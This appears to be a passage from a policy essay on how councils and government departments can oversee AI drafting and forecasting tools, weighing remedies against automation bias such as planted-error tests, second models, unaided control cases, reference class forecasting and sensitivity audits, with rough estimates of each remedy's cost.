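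Central government departments must also publish details of such tools on a public register, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Home Office has registered one system, for visitor visas, and says it is completing other records retrospectively. The courts service and the prosecution service have registered their summarising tools. Councils can use the register but don't have to, so a resident may not find out that AI drafted the report on a neighbour's extension. Electronic Immigration Network reports that Robin Allen and two other barristers concluded in March 2026 that not telling asylum applicants about the use of such tools is likely to be unlawful. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling, but the barristers' argument about fair procedure could matter in planning too.

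### Helping the officer catch mistakes

Better checking takes time, so the cost matters. The workloads below are guesses, but they show how much each remedy might take from the roughly 2,230 hours a year that PlanAssist could save a council with 770 householder applications:

| Remedy | What it might involve | Hours a year | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | 20 minutes on every case | 257 | 12% |
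| A question that forces reflection | 3 minutes on every case | 39 | 2% |
| Checking the reasons and citations | 10 minutes on every case | 128 | 6% |
| Planted errors | 20 dummy cases, 3.1 hours each | 62 | 3% |
| A second model | 30 minutes on 73 disagreements | 37 | 2% |
| Leaving some cases unaided | 77 cases without the tool, plus 154 half-hour reviews | 300 | 13% |

A council that took all of these measures would still keep nearly two-thirds of the time saved. The measures mainly counter automation bias, although planted errors and unaided cases also help to validate how the tool and officer work together.

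Judging first means the officer notes her own provisional decision before the tool shows its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, the tendency of people to agree more often with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A manager could also use the notes to see how often the tool changed an officer's mind, and have some of those cases reviewed to check whether the change was an improvement. But officers may cling to a first opinion, and research that Green cites found that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Officers in a hurry may also write "looks fine" every time.

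A forced question interrupts the officer just before she approves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such "points of friction" but did not test them in their paper. Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when rejecting an error took extra work, so agreeing with a planning tool should take at least as much work as disagreeing. For example, the tool could require an officer who agrees to name the policy that the extension comes closest to breaching. If the same question appears 770 times a year, approval fatigue will set in, so the question probably works better on selected cases.

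Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have one of the weaker records. Green cites studies in which they didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions, and others in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one of the latter, the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Explanations also made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. But Spatola, citing a Stanford University analysis, says they can reduce over-reliance when checking an explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

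A link that opens the daylight policy at the right paragraph meets the first condition, while a page about why a traffic model is sound does not. Caseworkers in the Home Office pilot complained that their summaries had no references to the transcript, and some said the summaries saved them little time as a result. But links help only if officers open them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

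Showing uncertainty adds almost no work for an officer, since the tool marks the cases where its confidence is lower. If 100 marked cases out of 1,000 contained 30 of the tool's 50 mistakes, she would know where to spend her time. The West Point cadets took account of how well tested their adviser was, so trained people can use information about reliability, though the public hardly did. The developer also has to test the confidence figures, because they can be as badly inflated as those of Washington's rat model were in the special inspections. An officer who checked cases less carefully because of inflated figures would be better off without them.

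### Testing the officer and the tool together

A council could test its officers by adding invented applications with faulty drafts to their queues and counting how many of the faulty drafts they catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use, when he expects their vigilance to have dropped.

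One council would learn little from its own test. If its officers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If 15 councils pooled 300 cases and officers caught 180, the range would narrow to between 54% and 66%. The test drafts should include omissions as well as false statements, or officers will learn to look only for false statements. Officers should know that the council runs these tests. Managers should use the results to judge the tool and the workload rather than individual officers, because an officer who fears punishment for missing a planted error has a new reason to override good advice.

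A second model can assess each application separately, and the officer can look harder where the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 50 applications in 1,000 and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 95 applications, including all but two or three of the first model's mistakes. But if both use the same old flood map, and it causes 30 of each model's 50 mistakes, they will agree on all 30. The officer would then feel surer about the cases that most need checking. Buying the second model from a different supplier won't help unless it also uses different data sources. Agreement between the models is also automated advice, so it could deepen the bias that the second model is meant to correct.

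A council can leave some cases unaided to compare with those where officers use the tool. The Home Office did this in its pilot, but it chose the offices by availability and relied on staff to log their own times. A council could instead pick one application in ten at random for officers to assess without the tool. Independent planners would then review those decisions and an equal number of aided ones, without knowing which were which. With 77 of each, a single council could detect only a large difference. Fifteen councils together would have 1,155 of each, and if about 6% of decisions were wrong, they could measure the difference to within two percentage points.

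The unaided cases would also keep officers in practice and supply decisions that the tool had not influenced. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into an AI system's training. If a developer treats every approved draft as correct, it trains the next version to repeat the mistakes that officers missed. This is a form of performativity, and the other remedies in the table do little about it. The drawback is that one applicant in ten gets a slower assessment, which is easier to defend if the council chooses the cases at random and explains why it does so.

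### Remedies for forecasts

These methods don't work for a forecast of traffic in 2040, because nobody can plant a known error when the correct figure isn't known yet. An overseer can still check how far off similar past forecasts were and adjust the new one accordingly, a method called reference class forecasting.

The toll roads Robert Bain studied carried 23% less traffic than forecast on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Applied to the Clem7 tunnel's forecast of 95,000 vehicles a day, that record suggests about 73,000, with about a two-in-three chance of traffic between 48,000 and 98,000. The tunnel actually carried 26,000. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the chance of traffic that low would have been about 3%, so the correction would not have predicted the collapse. But it would have given shareholders reason to expect far less traffic than the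 share document forecast, and nobody would have needed to understand the model to apply it.

The calculation takes an afternoon once the record exists. It protects well against weak validation because the modeller didn't choose the past outcomes it relies on, and it works whether the old forecasts were too high because of lying, optimism or the winner's curse. Its weakness is that promoters who know an official will cut their forecast by 23% can first raise it by 30%, which cancels the cut. The official also has to decide which past projects count as similar, and promoters can always give reasons why their tunnel is different.

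The main reason to publish outcomes after a project opens is to build the record. England's National Highways does this for its major road schemes. The evaluations cost money because they need new traffic counts and analysis, and they come too late to help with decisions about that road, but they can inform decisions about the next one. They address performativity only if evaluators estimate what traffic would have been without the road, as they do under the current method. Because National Highways is judging its own schemes and campaigners have disputed its findings on induced traffic, it should release the data along with its conclusions.

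Sensitivity auditing happens before the decision. It goes beyond a sensitivity analysis by asking who chose the numbers, who benefits from them, what the model leaves out and whether anyone has played down the uncertainty. The Clem7 forecast had perhaps 20 key assumptions, all of them favourable according to one of its forecasters. If each pushed the result up by only 2%, the total would be

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

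or 49% too high. An analyst who varied the assumptions one at a time would see 20 harmless changes of 2%. An auditor who asked why all 20 leaned the same way would find the problem.

An audit needs an independent modeller, perhaps several weeks, and access to files that a consultancy may not want to release. It is meant mainly to catch weak validation, but it can also address performativity if the auditor asks what the forecast itself will cause, such as homes that nobody would build without the road. The cost is trivial for a £300 million scheme and far too high for a single loft conversion, but one audit of the tool that drafts the report could cover every council that uses it.
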